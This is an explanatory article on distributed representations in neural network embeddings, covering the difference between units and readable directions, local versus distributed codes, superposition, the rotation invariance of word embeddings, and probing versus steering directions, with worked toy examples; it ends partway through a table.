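# Distributed representations and interpretable axes in neural network embeddings

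## Units, directions and the apparent conflict

In a distributed representation, a neural network encodes each thing as a pattern over many of its internal numbers, called units, and each unit helps encode many things. The idea goes back to work in psychology and AI in the 1980s, and today's language models encode words this way. Yet researchers who study these models keep finding parts of the encoding that have a plain meaning, such as a direction along which plural nouns score higher than singular ones. These findings seem to contradict the idea of a distributed representation, but whether they do depends on the difference between a unit and a direction.

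### From units to directions

A neural network turns its input, such as a word, into a list of numbers, then computes further lists from it, layer by layer. Each number in a list is the output of one unit, or neuron. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of a layer, but people use the word both for the number and for the component that computes it. The list that a network uses to represent a word or other input is called its embedding.

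A list of numbers is also a point in space. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a rating method that psychologists began to use in the 1950s. Each word gets three scores, for how pleasant it is, how intense an emotion it provokes and how much control it suggests. "Courageous" scores (8.0, 5.5, 7.4) and "heartbreak" scores (2.5, 5.7, 3.6), so each word is a point in three-dimensional space. People chose these scales, so every number has a known meaning. When a network learns word embeddings from text, nobody chooses the dimensions, and Jurafsky and Martin remark that they "don't have a clear interpretation". Learned embeddings are also much longer, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers for simple word embeddings and 12,288 for the 2020 language model GPT-3, as Sanderson and Sun (2024) note in *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*.

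The space has one coordinate axis per unit, called a native axis. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) calls the full set of these axes the native basis. With two units, the space is like a sheet of graph paper, with the first unit's value running from left to right and the second's running up and down. A direction is any line through this space, whether or not it lies along an axis. It can also be written as a vector. For example, (1, 0) is the first native axis, and (3, 4) is a slanted line that rises four squares for every three it goes to the right.

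The dot product measures how well two vectors line up. Multiply the matching entries and add the results:

v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

The dot product of (7, 1) and (3, 4) is 7 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 25. The result is positive when the vectors point in a similar direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. It also grows with the length of both vectors, so the vector that represents the direction is first scaled to length one to keep its length from affecting the result. The length of (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of (7, 1) with (0.6, 0.8) is 5, which is the projection of (7, 1) onto the direction. Reading a single unit is a special case of projection. The projection of (7, 1) onto (1, 0) is 7, the first unit's value.

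An invented network with two units and four words shows why the choice of direction matters.

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) | Projection onto (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| cats | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| car | −4 | 3 | 0 | −5 |
| cars | −1 | 7 | 5 | −5 |

No cut-off on either unit alone separates the plural words from the singular ones, because unit 1 is higher for "cat" than for "cars" and unit 2 is higher for "car" than for "cats". The projection onto (0.6, 0.8) does separate them, with a value of 0 for both singular words and 5 for both plural ones. The other slanted direction separates animals from vehicles. The plural direction is easy to find in this case because the offsets "cats" minus "cat" and "cars" minus "car" are both (3, 4).

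Levine describes the corresponding test for a real language model. The tester gives the model the words "The keys on the table" and stops the computation at the vector for the last word. A direction passes the test for grammatical number if a projection onto it above some threshold predicts that the subject of the sentence is plural. Researchers call a property that the network represents, such as plural, a feature. A direction that passes such a test for some feature is a readable direction.

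### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent things is to give each one its own unit, so that a network has one unit for chimpanzees and another for gorillas. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation (also known as a local code) in their 1986 book chapter, *Distributed Representations*. They define a distributed representation as one in which "a pattern of activity distributed over many computing elements", or units, represents each entity, and each unit "is involved in representing many different entities". Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* describes this as a many-to-many relationship between concepts and neurons.

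Local codes are easy to understand, build by hand and learn, as Hinton grants, but they have trouble representing combinations. A big yellow Volkswagen would need its own unit, and it is unclear whether that unit exists in advance or is created when needed, or how it relates to the units for "big", "yellow" and "Volkswagen". With ten sizes, ten colours and ten makes of car, a local code needs 1,000 units, one for every combination, while a code with one unit for each size, colour and make needs only 30.

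The main benefit Hinton and colleagues claim for distributed codes is that they generalise automatically. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network with a distributed code generalises this way without any extra mechanism. Learning the new fact changes the strengths of the connections from the units active for chimpanzees, and the pattern for gorillas shares many of those units.

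Suppose a network represents chimpanzee as (1, 1, 1) and gorilla as (1, 1, 0), and a "likes onions" unit adds up what it receives through three connections, each with strength 0 at the start. Learning that chimpanzees like onions strengthens every connection from an active unit by 1. The chimpanzee pattern now produces 3 and the gorilla pattern produces 2, although the network was taught only about chimpanzees. Under a local code, with chimpanzee as (1, 0) and gorilla as (0, 1), the same lesson produces 1 for chimpanzees and 0 for gorillas.

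The estimate for gorillas can also fall again if the network next learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions. This correction weakens the connections from the units that all apes share, and the knowledge about onions stays with the units that set chimpanzees apart. This works only if one group of units has an identical pattern for every ape and another group holds what distinguishes one ape from the next. Hinton and colleagues call the small properties that such units encode "microfeatures". How well the network generalises therefore depends on the patterns, and Hinton and colleagues name the choice of patterns as one of the hard problems still to solve.

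They claim several other advantages. A partial or slightly wrong description can retrieve a whole memory, because the active units fill in the rest of the pattern. A network can learn a new concept by adjusting existing connections, without needing a spare unit. Damage also does less harm. In one simulation, a network learned to map 20 three-letter strings to randomly chosen meanings with 99.9% accuracy. When the researchers removed one of its 20 intermediate units, the error rate typically rose a little for several words, and no word was lost entirely. The network made 140 errors in 10,000 such tests.

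Local codes can do some of this as well. If activity spreads from the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar animals, what the network has learned about one animal partly applies to the others. Hinton and colleagues concede that such a system is hard to distinguish cleanly from a distributed one.

### Where the argument goes wrong

The 1986 definition and the plural direction seem to clash, and one can state the clash as a short argument:

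1. Embeddings are distributed representations.
2. So no single part of an embedding stands for a single property.
3. Yet embeddings contain a plural direction and a gender direction.

Good evidence supports the third statement. Sanderson and Sun subtracted the vector for "cat" from the vector for "cats" in a simple word-embedding model and found that plural nouns consistently had higher dot products with this offset than singular nouns did. The offset "woman" minus "man" similarly suggests a gender direction.

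Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because the definition is about units and the finding is about directions. The argument sounds better than it is because the word "part" covers both. The four-word network above fully satisfies the definition, since each word is a pattern over both units and each unit helps to represent all four words. It still has a perfect plural direction, although it has no plural unit.

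Even as a statement about units, step 2 is too strong. The definition excludes a code with one unit per entity, but it allows a unit for a property that many entities share. A unit that is active for every ape helps to represent chimpanzees, gorillas and gibbons, as the definition requires, and one could still label it "ape". In their summary, Hinton and colleagues describe distributed codes as patterns in which each unit encodes a microfeature. Hinton compares calling a representation distributed to calling an object "moving", presumably because both descriptions are relative. A code can be distributed with respect to animals and local with respect to their properties.

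The units of trained networks often have no clear labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of trained networks, reports that individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have increasingly turned to directions for that reason.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Sonnet, illustrates how much readable directions can differ from units. The researchers used an automatic method to find many directions in one of the model's internal vectors, then looked for neurons in the preceding layers that behaved the same way. For 82% of the directions, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also inspected the best matches for a random set of directions by hand and saw almost no resemblance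 in meaning. So the method had not merely rediscovered single neurons. However, because the comparison was with neurons in earlier layers, it does not show whether the coordinates of the vector that contains the directions are themselves meaningful.

### What remains open

Resolving the apparent contradiction does not settle which properties have directions. The definition of a distributed representation does not guarantee a direction for plurality, for example. Whether a network has one depends on the outcome of its training, so researchers have to test each property separately.

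Whether the native axes are better than other directions is a separate question. De Varda and colleagues point out that if the axes are arbitrary, reading single units reveals nothing that reading random directions would not. If they are not arbitrary, methods that ignore them miss something. The existence of polysemantic units does not settle the question, because a unit that responds to many things may still favour one property more strongly than a random mixture of all units would. Across 12 language models, de Varda and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage for the native axes over randomly rotated ones.

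Some distributed codes have no readable direction for the property one cares about. Hinton and colleagues give an example with three-letter strings and one unit for each letter in each position. "Wig" and "leg" are words, but "weg" and "lig" are not. Every string has its own pattern, but no direction separates the words from the non-words, because the two words together contain the same letters in the same positions as the two non-words. Whatever weight each letter has, the two words' scores add up to the same total as the two non-words' scores, so the words cannot both lie above a threshold while the non-words both lie below it. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes a denser code in which four on-off units represent every coloured shape in a small set, and most of the colours and shapes have no direction either.

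A unit can therefore be unreadable for quite different reasons. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists two of them. The features may lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the native axes, or they may not be directions at all. In the four-word network, a new pair of axes would be enough to make "plural" readable. No choice of axes would make "is a word" readable in the letter code, so the remedy is to add units for pairs of letters, such as "w" followed by "i".

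## What "distributed representation" means in deep learning

Different kinds of codes meet the 1986 definition of a distributed representation. In some, every unit has a plain meaning. Others can be read only along directions that combine several units, and still others make sense only as whole patterns. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, called the terms "local" and "distributed" a poor description of how neurons encode information.

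### Microfeatures and the family-tree network

Hinton and colleagues viewed each active unit as a microfeature of the item, and each connection as a small, plausible inference from one microfeature to another. On this view, each unit stands for a set of items, and the active units together identify the one item that belongs to all their sets. The same animal can count as both an ape and a pet because each type corresponds to a different group of its microfeatures. Each unit has its own meaning, although there may be no word for it.

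In many early demonstrations the experimenters chose the patterns, but Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, let training determine them. The task used two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian, with identical structure. Twelve relationship words such as "father" and "aunt" yield 104 facts about these people, for example that Colin's aunts include Jennifer. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to output everyone who fit.

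Each person had one input unit, so all 24 people were equally different from one another and nothing in the input marked anyone as old or Italian. These 24 units fed a layer of only six units, which had to represent each person as a pattern of activity. Another six units did the same for the relationships, and two further layers led to 24 output units, one per person. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another that started from different random weights.

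Hinton then examined the connections into the six person units. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded the person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle one, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. These properties appear nowhere in the input, but they help predict the answers. For instance, husbands and wives in these trees always belong to the same generation, so a woman's generation determines her husband's. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the same position. This similarity caused a slight error in every test case, where the network also weakly activated the right answer's counterpart in the other family.

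This network represented each person as a pattern across six units, and at least three of those units were interpretable on their own. The example is small, however, and Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. None of the six units encoded an obvious property, the person's sex, probably because the relationship word already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the first person's sex adds no information. The sex of the answer does matter in the relationship layer, where one unit only predicted it.

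### Four codes for coloured shapes

Thorpe's 1989 work on neural coding illustrates the differences with four codes for the same 16 stimuli, which are four shapes in four colours. Olah argues that placing these codes on a scale from local to highly distributed mixes up two separate strategies. Composition represents a thing as a combination of features that can vary independently. Superposition stores more features than there are units by letting their patterns overlap.

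The table lists the active units for four of the 16 stimuli. The patterns in the last two columns are illustrative, chosen to fit Olah's description.

| Stimulus | Local (16 units) | Semi-local (8 units) | Semi-distributed (6 units) | Highly distributed (4 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green square | "green square" | "green", "square" | A, B, D, E | P, Q |
| green circle | "green circle" | "green", "circle" | A, B, D, F | R, S |
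| red square | "red square" | "red", "square" | A, C, D, E | P, R |
| red circle | "red circle" | "red", "circle" | A, C, D, F | Q, S |

The local code is wasteful but flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time, and a later unit can respond to any set of stimuli, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. Adding up the four red units also gives a perfect reading of "red", but Olah doubts that this code has a red feature, since it represents a red square and a red circle as unrelated. Finding a direction that reads out a property therefore does not show that the network builds its representations from that property.

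The semi-local code uses composition, with a readable unit for each colour and each shape. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an earlier paper on how networks store features, likewise notes that a code can be fully distributed in this sense without superposition. The semi-local code can be ambiguous when two objects are present, because a red circle and a blue square activate the same four units as a red square and a blue circle. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem, since the code does not record which colour goes with which shape.

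A version of the same problem arises in language models. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that if a vector is just a sum of features, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same vector. They propose that networks bind each content to its position by multiplying every number in the content's vector by every number in the position's vector, and then add up the results for all positions. On simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", approximations of this form captured over 90% of the variance in the vectors of three embedding models and over 60% in those of three large language models. If no position's vector is a linear combination of the others, a linear operation can recover whatever fills a given position, so one can read from the vector that the subject is an actor, not just that the sentence mentions an actor.

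The highly distributed code needs only four units, since four on-off units have 16 patterns. In the table, the two green stimuli together activate each unit once, and so do the two red ones. No direction can therefore separate green from red, for the same reason that none separates the three-letter words from the non-words in the letter code. Olah mentions another drawback, that such a code generally cannot represent things in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

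Four units can also form a readable code. Two of them could encode the colour as 00, 01, 10 or 11, and the other two could encode the shape in the same way. A threshold along a suitable direction would then pick out any one colour. The highly distributed code is unreadable because it assigns patterns to whole stimuli without regard to the features they share.

The semi-distributed code combines both strategies. Colours and shapes still vary independently, but four colours share three units. Of the two colours missing from the table, one could activate B and C, and the other none of the three units. Unit A is ambiguous because it is active for both green and red. The sum of A and B is 2 for green and at most 1 for every other colour, so a direction identifies green even though no single unit does.

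Olah also mentions a "trivial" sense of "distributed", in which a code that nobody would call distributed has only been rotated. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of what individual neurons in language models encode, lists rotation as a cause of distributed codes alongside composition and superposition. Suppose a local code represents chimpanzee as (1, 0) and gorilla as (0, 1). Rotating it by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the resulting code meets the 1986 definition.

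Yet the dot product of the two patterns is still zero, so what the network learns about chimpanzees doesn't affect how it treats gorillas. Hinton and colleagues knew that orthogonal patterns prevent generalisation as well as interference, but their definition of distributed representation allows such patterns.

### How much a code can hold

Composition and superposition compete because a set of m on-off units has only 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, each of the 2ⁿ combinations needs its own pattern, so n cannot be larger than m. Items that never occur together need only one pattern each, so the units can represent 2ᵐ of them. Ten units can therefore represent 10 freely combinable features or 1,024 items that never occur together. Olah notes that retrieving the items in the second case takes a nonlinear step.

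Most features are somewhere in between. Suppose there are 100 features and at most two are ever present at once. That allows 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 combinations, and 13 binary units have enough patterns for all of them (2¹³ = 8,192). This does not guarantee a readable direction for every feature, but it shows why features that rarely occur together can share units.

The argument applies to on-off units. Hinton and colleagues observe that a single unit with unlimited precision could hold infinite information. In networks with continuous values, the practical limit presumably depends on how finely later layers can distinguish those values.

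Hinton and colleagues had already described a related trade-off under the name coarse coding. To encode the position of a dot on a plane, they assign each unit a wide circular zone that overlaps with the zones of other units. The set of active units then pins down the position. In a space with k dimensions, the accuracy a depends on the number of units n and the radius r of the zones:

a ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹

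Doubling the radius in a six-dimensional space therefore makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit is less precise. Each unit still has a label ("the dot is somewhere in this zone"), but only the combination of units gives the exact position. The method fails when many dots are present at once. As a rule of thumb, the zones should be about as wide as the gaps between the dots.

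Olah argues that composition lets a network generalise to new cases and superposition lets it store more features than it has units, so a network can gain more of one ability only by losing some of the other. The argument is an objection to the way writers sometimes credit distributed representations with both abilities.

### What deep-learning authors mean by it

The best-known deep-learning texts use the term mainly for composition. An early example is *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003), which is about predicting the next word of a text. This is hard because almost every long sequence of words is new. A full table of probabilities for ten-word sequences from a vocabulary of 100,000 words would have about 10⁵⁰ entries.

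Bengio and colleagues' solution was to give each word in a vocabulary of about 17,000 a "distributed word feature vector" of 30 to 100 numbers. The network learned these vectors while learning to predict the next word from them. They describe the vector as representing different aspects of a word. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, and so do "walking" and "running", then training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also makes the network assign a higher probability to "A dog was running in a room". Six words in the first sentence have a close substitute, so training on it affects the probabilities of 2⁶ = 64 sentences, counting the original.

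However, each of these numbers may not be interpretable on its own, even though it is called a "feature." Training rewarded only good predictions, so the aspects could just as well lie along directions that combine several numbers.

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville state the compositional idea most directly, in a 2015 draft of their textbook *Deep Learning*. They define a distributed representation as one that can express exponentially many concepts by composing the activation of many features. With n on-off features there are 2ⁿ configurations, while a code with one unit per category has only n. They add that attaching several symbolic attributes to each symbol would also produce a distributed representation, so a list such as "animal, furry, plural" would qualify, even though it is easy to read.

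Their main example is a network that looks at a photograph of a person and detects whether the person is a child, is male or female, and wears glasses. It can learn to detect glasses without having seen every combination of age and sex with and without them. This is a statistical advantage, and they illustrate it with geometry. If each feature divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary, then n boundaries in d dimensions create up to

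C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j boundaries out of n. Ten lines on a plane create up to 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions. A method that treats every region as its own category needs examples from all 56, but a distributed code only has to learn where the ten lines are.

The saving depends on the assumption that separate underlying factors explain the data. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that an ideal representation "disentangles" these factors, but they concede that an arbitrary division of the space would still need a correspondingly large number of units and examples. They also doubt that a single linear classifier could detect sex or glasses from an image, so the interpretable features should appear only after several layers. The study site 1Cademy describes the hypothesis of disentangled factors in terms of directions, each of which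 can correspond to a different underlying variable.

Other authors use the term almost the opposite way. *Codebook Features* (2023), a paper on making networks easier to interpret, says that distributed representations let a network represent more concepts than it has units but make the units uninterpretable, which is a description of superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the broader meaning, in which concepts are combinations of neuron activations. Its example is a human brain cell that became famous for responding to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared in the same sitcom. Readers therefore have to check which of these codes a deep learning paper means by "distributed".

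### Distributed and distributional

The similar word "distributional" refers to where a representation comes from. A distributional representation of a word is derived from the contexts in which the word occurs. Goldberg complains in the 2015 lecture slides *word embeddings what, how and whither* that researchers had started to say "distributed word embeddings" for what was really the old distributional approach "in a shiny new dress".

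Goldberg's main evidence is an analysis of word2vec, a popular program for learning word embeddings. In one of its versions, training raises the dot product of a word's vector w and a context's vector c when the two occur together in a text, and lowers it for randomly chosen pairs. Levy and Goldberg proved that with long enough vectors and enough training, the result is

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

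PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the word and the context occur together to how often they would by chance. Here k is the number of random pairs for each real one. Researchers had been building tables of PMI values for decades, and the program in effect compresses such a table into shorter vectors.

An embedding can be both distributed and distributional, but neither property implies the other. The psychologists' three ratings per word form a distributed code that does not depend on the contexts in which the words appear. The uncompressed PMI table is distributional, and it is also distributed because the words share its columns. Each column is easy to interpret because it stands for a known context, but single columns are no longer easy to interpret after word2vec compresses the table.

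The choice of contexts also affects which properties an embedding captures. When Levy and Goldberg used the surrounding words as contexts, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other words from Harry Potter, such as "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". When they used grammatical relations instead, the nearest neighbours were other schools, such as "Sunnydale" and "Greendale". Both embeddings are equally distributed, but a direction for "is a school" is presumably easier to find in the second.

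### Van Gelder's stricter definition

The philosopher Tim van Gelder defended a sense of "distributed" that looks much harder to reconcile with readable features. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises his argument that the essential property is superposition, meaning that the same resources represent several contents at once. Using many units per item is not enough, because a mental image in the brain is also spread over many neurons, and hardly anyone would call it distributed. Coarse coding is not distinctive either, since one can redraw it as the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), a single point in the space of representations stands for many contents simultaneously, which makes distributed schemes incompatible with symbolic ones.

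A network's connections provide the best case for this view. Van Gelder's *Distributed vs. local representation* notes that networks routinely use one set of weights to represent many associations between inputs and outputs. If every association depends on all the weights, no single weight stores any one of them. This fits the damage experiment in the 1986 chapter, where removing one unit did not completely wipe out any word.

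Taken strictly, the definition excludes any code that reserves separate units for separate contents, including the local code for coloured shapes. It also excludes the semi-local code if the contents are colours and shapes, because the "green" unit represents only green. In a fully superposed code, no unit would represent just "plural" or just "Italian".

The definition excludes fewer codes when the contents are whole items. LibreTexts points out that microfeature codes count as superposed because one feature unit helps represent many concepts, and that the same is true of the feature lists in classical symbolic theories. This is a problem for the claim that distributed and symbolic schemes are incompatible. Van Gelder could reply that superposition comes in degrees and that two concepts that share few features are only slightly superposed. But the people in Hinton's family-tree network shared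 all six units, and unit 2 still encoded generation.

Nor does the definition exclude readable directions. In the four-word network with two units, the vector for "cats" was (7, 1), which is exactly

5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6)

The first part encodes "plural" and the second "animal". Both use both units, so the two contents share all the available resources, and one point represents them together. Still, projecting that point onto either part's direction recovers that part's content exactly. LibreTexts notes that superposition depends on how one defines and measures the resources. Here, the code is completely superposed if the resources are units, but not if they are directions, because each content has its own direction.

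"Superposition" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with van Gelder's. Smolensky defined it in 1990 as representing a combination by the sum of the representations of its parts, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) adopts this definition. The vector for "cats" fits that definition, although it contains no more features than dimensions. Olah's sense requires more features than dimensions, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* classes superposition in this sense as a subtype of distributed representation.

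*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives a counterexample to that classification. A model could have 100 neurons that each encode one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Together they would encode 200 features, each on a single neuron rather than spread over many. Knowing whether the text was code or romance would be enough to tell which of its two features a neuron was representing.

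## What rotating an embedding changes and what it leaves alone

Rotating an embedding can turn a code in which every unit has a clear meaning into a distributed one without losing any information. The individual units no longer have clear meanings, but the directions that encode the features rotate with the embedding and remain just as readable.

### Four words before and after

Suppose unit 1 encodes gender, with −1 for male and 1 for female, and unit 2 encodes number, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "Man" is then (−1, −1), "woman" is (1, −1), "men" is (−1, 1) and "women" is (1, 1). Now rotate the code by about 53 degrees, which replaces each pair (x, y) with two new numbers:

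new unit 1 = 0.6x − 0.8y

new unit 2 = 0.8x + 0.6y

This is the same as multiplying each vector by a matrix Q with the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

| Word | Original code | Rotated code | Rotated code projected onto (0.6, 0.8) | Rotated code projected onto (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | −1 |
| woman | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | −1 |
| men | (−1, 1) | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 | 1 |
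| women | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | 1 |

Each unit now depends on both features. Going from "woman" to "man" lowers unit 1 from 1.4 to 0.2, and going from "woman" to "women" lowers it to −0.2, so a drop in unit 1 could come from a change in gender or number.

The offsets are still consistent after the rotation. "Woman" minus "man" and "women" minus "men" both equal (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Scaled to length one, this offset is (0.6, 0.8), and projecting the rotated vectors onto it returns the original gender values exactly. Projecting onto (−0.8, 0.6) does the same for grammatical number. These two directions are the old axes after rotation. Each feature is therefore spread over both units but can still be read by projecting onto a single direction.

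A cut-off at zero on the new unit 2 still separates the female words from the male ones, but barely, because "woman" has the value 0.2 and "men" has −0.2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, these two words would have the same value on unit 2, so no cut-off would work. The effect is much stronger in large embeddings. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, a random rotation spreads each feature's direction over all the units, so a typical unit's entry in that direction is only about 1/√1000, or 0.03.

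### What survives a rotation

Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that its rows have length one and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying by such a matrix leaves every dot product unchanged:

(Qu) · (Qv) = u · v

Rotation therefore preserves anything computed from dot products, including lengths, distances, angles and cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. "Man" and "woman" are at right angles and a distance of 2 apart in both codes.

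A rotation also preserves which features can be read out linearly, provided the readout is rotated with the embedding. If the dot product of r and v gives a feature's value, the dot product of Qr and Qv gives the same value. Similarly, a later layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W can multiply by WQᵀ instead, because the transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation.

Rotation changes individual coordinates and the ranking of words by their value on one unit. It can also raise or lower sparsity, the share of units at or near zero. The original code has no zeros, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives roughly (0, −1.4) for "man", (1.4, 0) for "woman", (−1.4, 0) for "men" and (0, 1.4) for "women". Each word now uses only one unit, but neither unit encodes gender or number, so a sparser code is not always easier to label.

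### Why training does not fix the axes

Word2vec trains its word vectors w and context vectors c on real and random pairs. Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018), in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification*, write out the quantity that training tries to maximise as

sum of log σ(w · c) over real pairs + sum of log σ(−w · c) over random pairs

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The vectors appear only inside dot products, so replacing every w with Qw and every c with Qc leaves the probabilities unchanged.

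For example, suppose the context word "her" has the vector (2, 0) in the original code. Its dot product is 2 with "woman" and −2 with "man", so the model assigns the two pairs probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. After the rotation, "her" is (1.2, 1.6), and its dot products with (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −1.4) are again 2 and −2. The two codes make identical predictions, so no amount of text could provide evidence for one over the other.

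Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* that averaging over all the embeddings that fit a text gives zero for every word, because flipping the sign of every number in an embedding gives another that fits equally well. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves a similar invariance for embeddings that feed a prediction layer, and advises interpreting predictions and structural relationships instead of coordinate values.

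The argument concerns only the objective. Training also involves an optimiser and, in most networks, activation functions, and both can treat the native axes differently from other directions.

### Changes that alter the angles

The objective leaves even more open than the rotation. Take any invertible matrix A, replace each w with Aw, and replace each c with A⁻ᵀc, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. The two changes cancel:

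(Aw) · (A⁻ᵀc) = w · c

The matrix A can stretch the space along some directions or slant it, so the objective does not fix lengths or angles either. In 300 dimensions, A has 90,000 free entries, while choosing a rotation takes only 44,850 numbers. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows that the same freedom exists in word2vec, in GloVe, which is another popular embedding method, and in the older latent semantic analysis.

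Mu and colleagues give an example with three words at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). A change that leaves the objective's value the same moves them to (0.75, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375). This shrinks the angle between the first two words from 90 degrees to about 7.

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two words by the angle between their vectors, which rescaling the axes can change. Carrington and colleagues compared these similarities with human ratings of word pairs in the WordSim-353 test. A 300-dimensional word2vec embedding had a rank correlation of 0.700 with the ratings. Rescaling its axes raised the correlation to 0.797, although both versions score equally well on word2vec's training objective. The researchers chose the 300 scale factors to fit the test itself, so the gain does not show that the rescaled embedding is better in general. When they applied random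 changes to a GloVe embedding instead, the original scored towards the top of the resulting range, so training probably does not produce a random one of the equally good solutions.

Mu and colleagues remove most of this freedom by subtracting from the objective a penalty proportional to the squared lengths of all word and context vectors. A change that shortens the word vectors tends to lengthen the context vectors. Mu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only rotations and reflections turn one optimal solution into another. They regard these as harmless because lengths and angles stay the same.

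Yrjänäinen and colleagues object that the solution is still not unique. They propose holding as many context vectors constant as there are dimensions, which also removes the rotations and lets researchers compare individual coordinates between runs. But the constant vectors can have any values as long as they are linearly independent, so the axes are unique only by convention and need not mean anything.

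### Adding a feature and reading it

If a transformation changes angles, the direction added to a vector to change a feature can differ from the direction used to read that feature. Shearing the original four words is an example. The shear replaces (x, y) with (x + y, y), which slants the code sideways.

| Word | Sheared code | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
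| man | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| woman | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| men | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| women | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Adding (2, 0) turns "man" into "woman" and "men" into "women", so moving along (1, 0) changes a word's gender. But the dot product with (1, 0) is a poor way to read gender, because "woman" and "men" both score 0. The dot product with (1, −1) identifies the gender of all four words correctly.

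This is because number now changes along (1, 1), which is no longer at right angles to (1, 0). Reading gender without also picking up number requires a direction at right angles to (1, 1), which is (1, −1). In general, under a change of coordinates A, a direction v that is added to embeddings becomes Av, and a direction r that is used to read them becomes A⁻ᵀr. For a rotation Q, both kinds of direction change in the same way because Q⁻ᵀ = Q, so directions that coincide before the rotation still coincide after it.

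Confusing the two has side effects. Adding (1, −1) to "men" gives (1, 0), which changes its gender to female, as intended, but also changes its number to 0, halfway between singular and plural.

Researchers call reading a feature probing and adding one steering, and they often use the same vector for both. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested whether this works in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They took the difference d between the average vector of examples with a concept and the average of those without it. They also measured the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the vectors vary among examples with the same label. From these they computed a family of directions proportional to

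(Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that one can choose. For gender in the sheared code, this formula gives (1 + λ, −1) up to length. As λ shrinks to zero, the result approaches the reading direction (1, −1). As λ grows, it approaches (1, 0), the direction to add.

For truthfulness and sentiment, too, the models' best direction for detecting the concept differed from the best one for steering. The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the plain difference d. Steering worked best along directions closer to d. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as d did when both were applied at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. Confusing the two directions matters less for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as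 well as d.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another with linear maps, using separate rules for probes and steering vectors. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. The steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. The maps may explain part of that loss, because they fit text about the concepts less well than neutral text.

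### Which changes count as the same representation

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which coordinate changes leave the representation the same. They compare three sets of changes, each containing the one before it.

| Permitted changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
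| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Distances, and everything in the rows below |
| These plus uniform scaling | Angles between directions, and everything in the row below |
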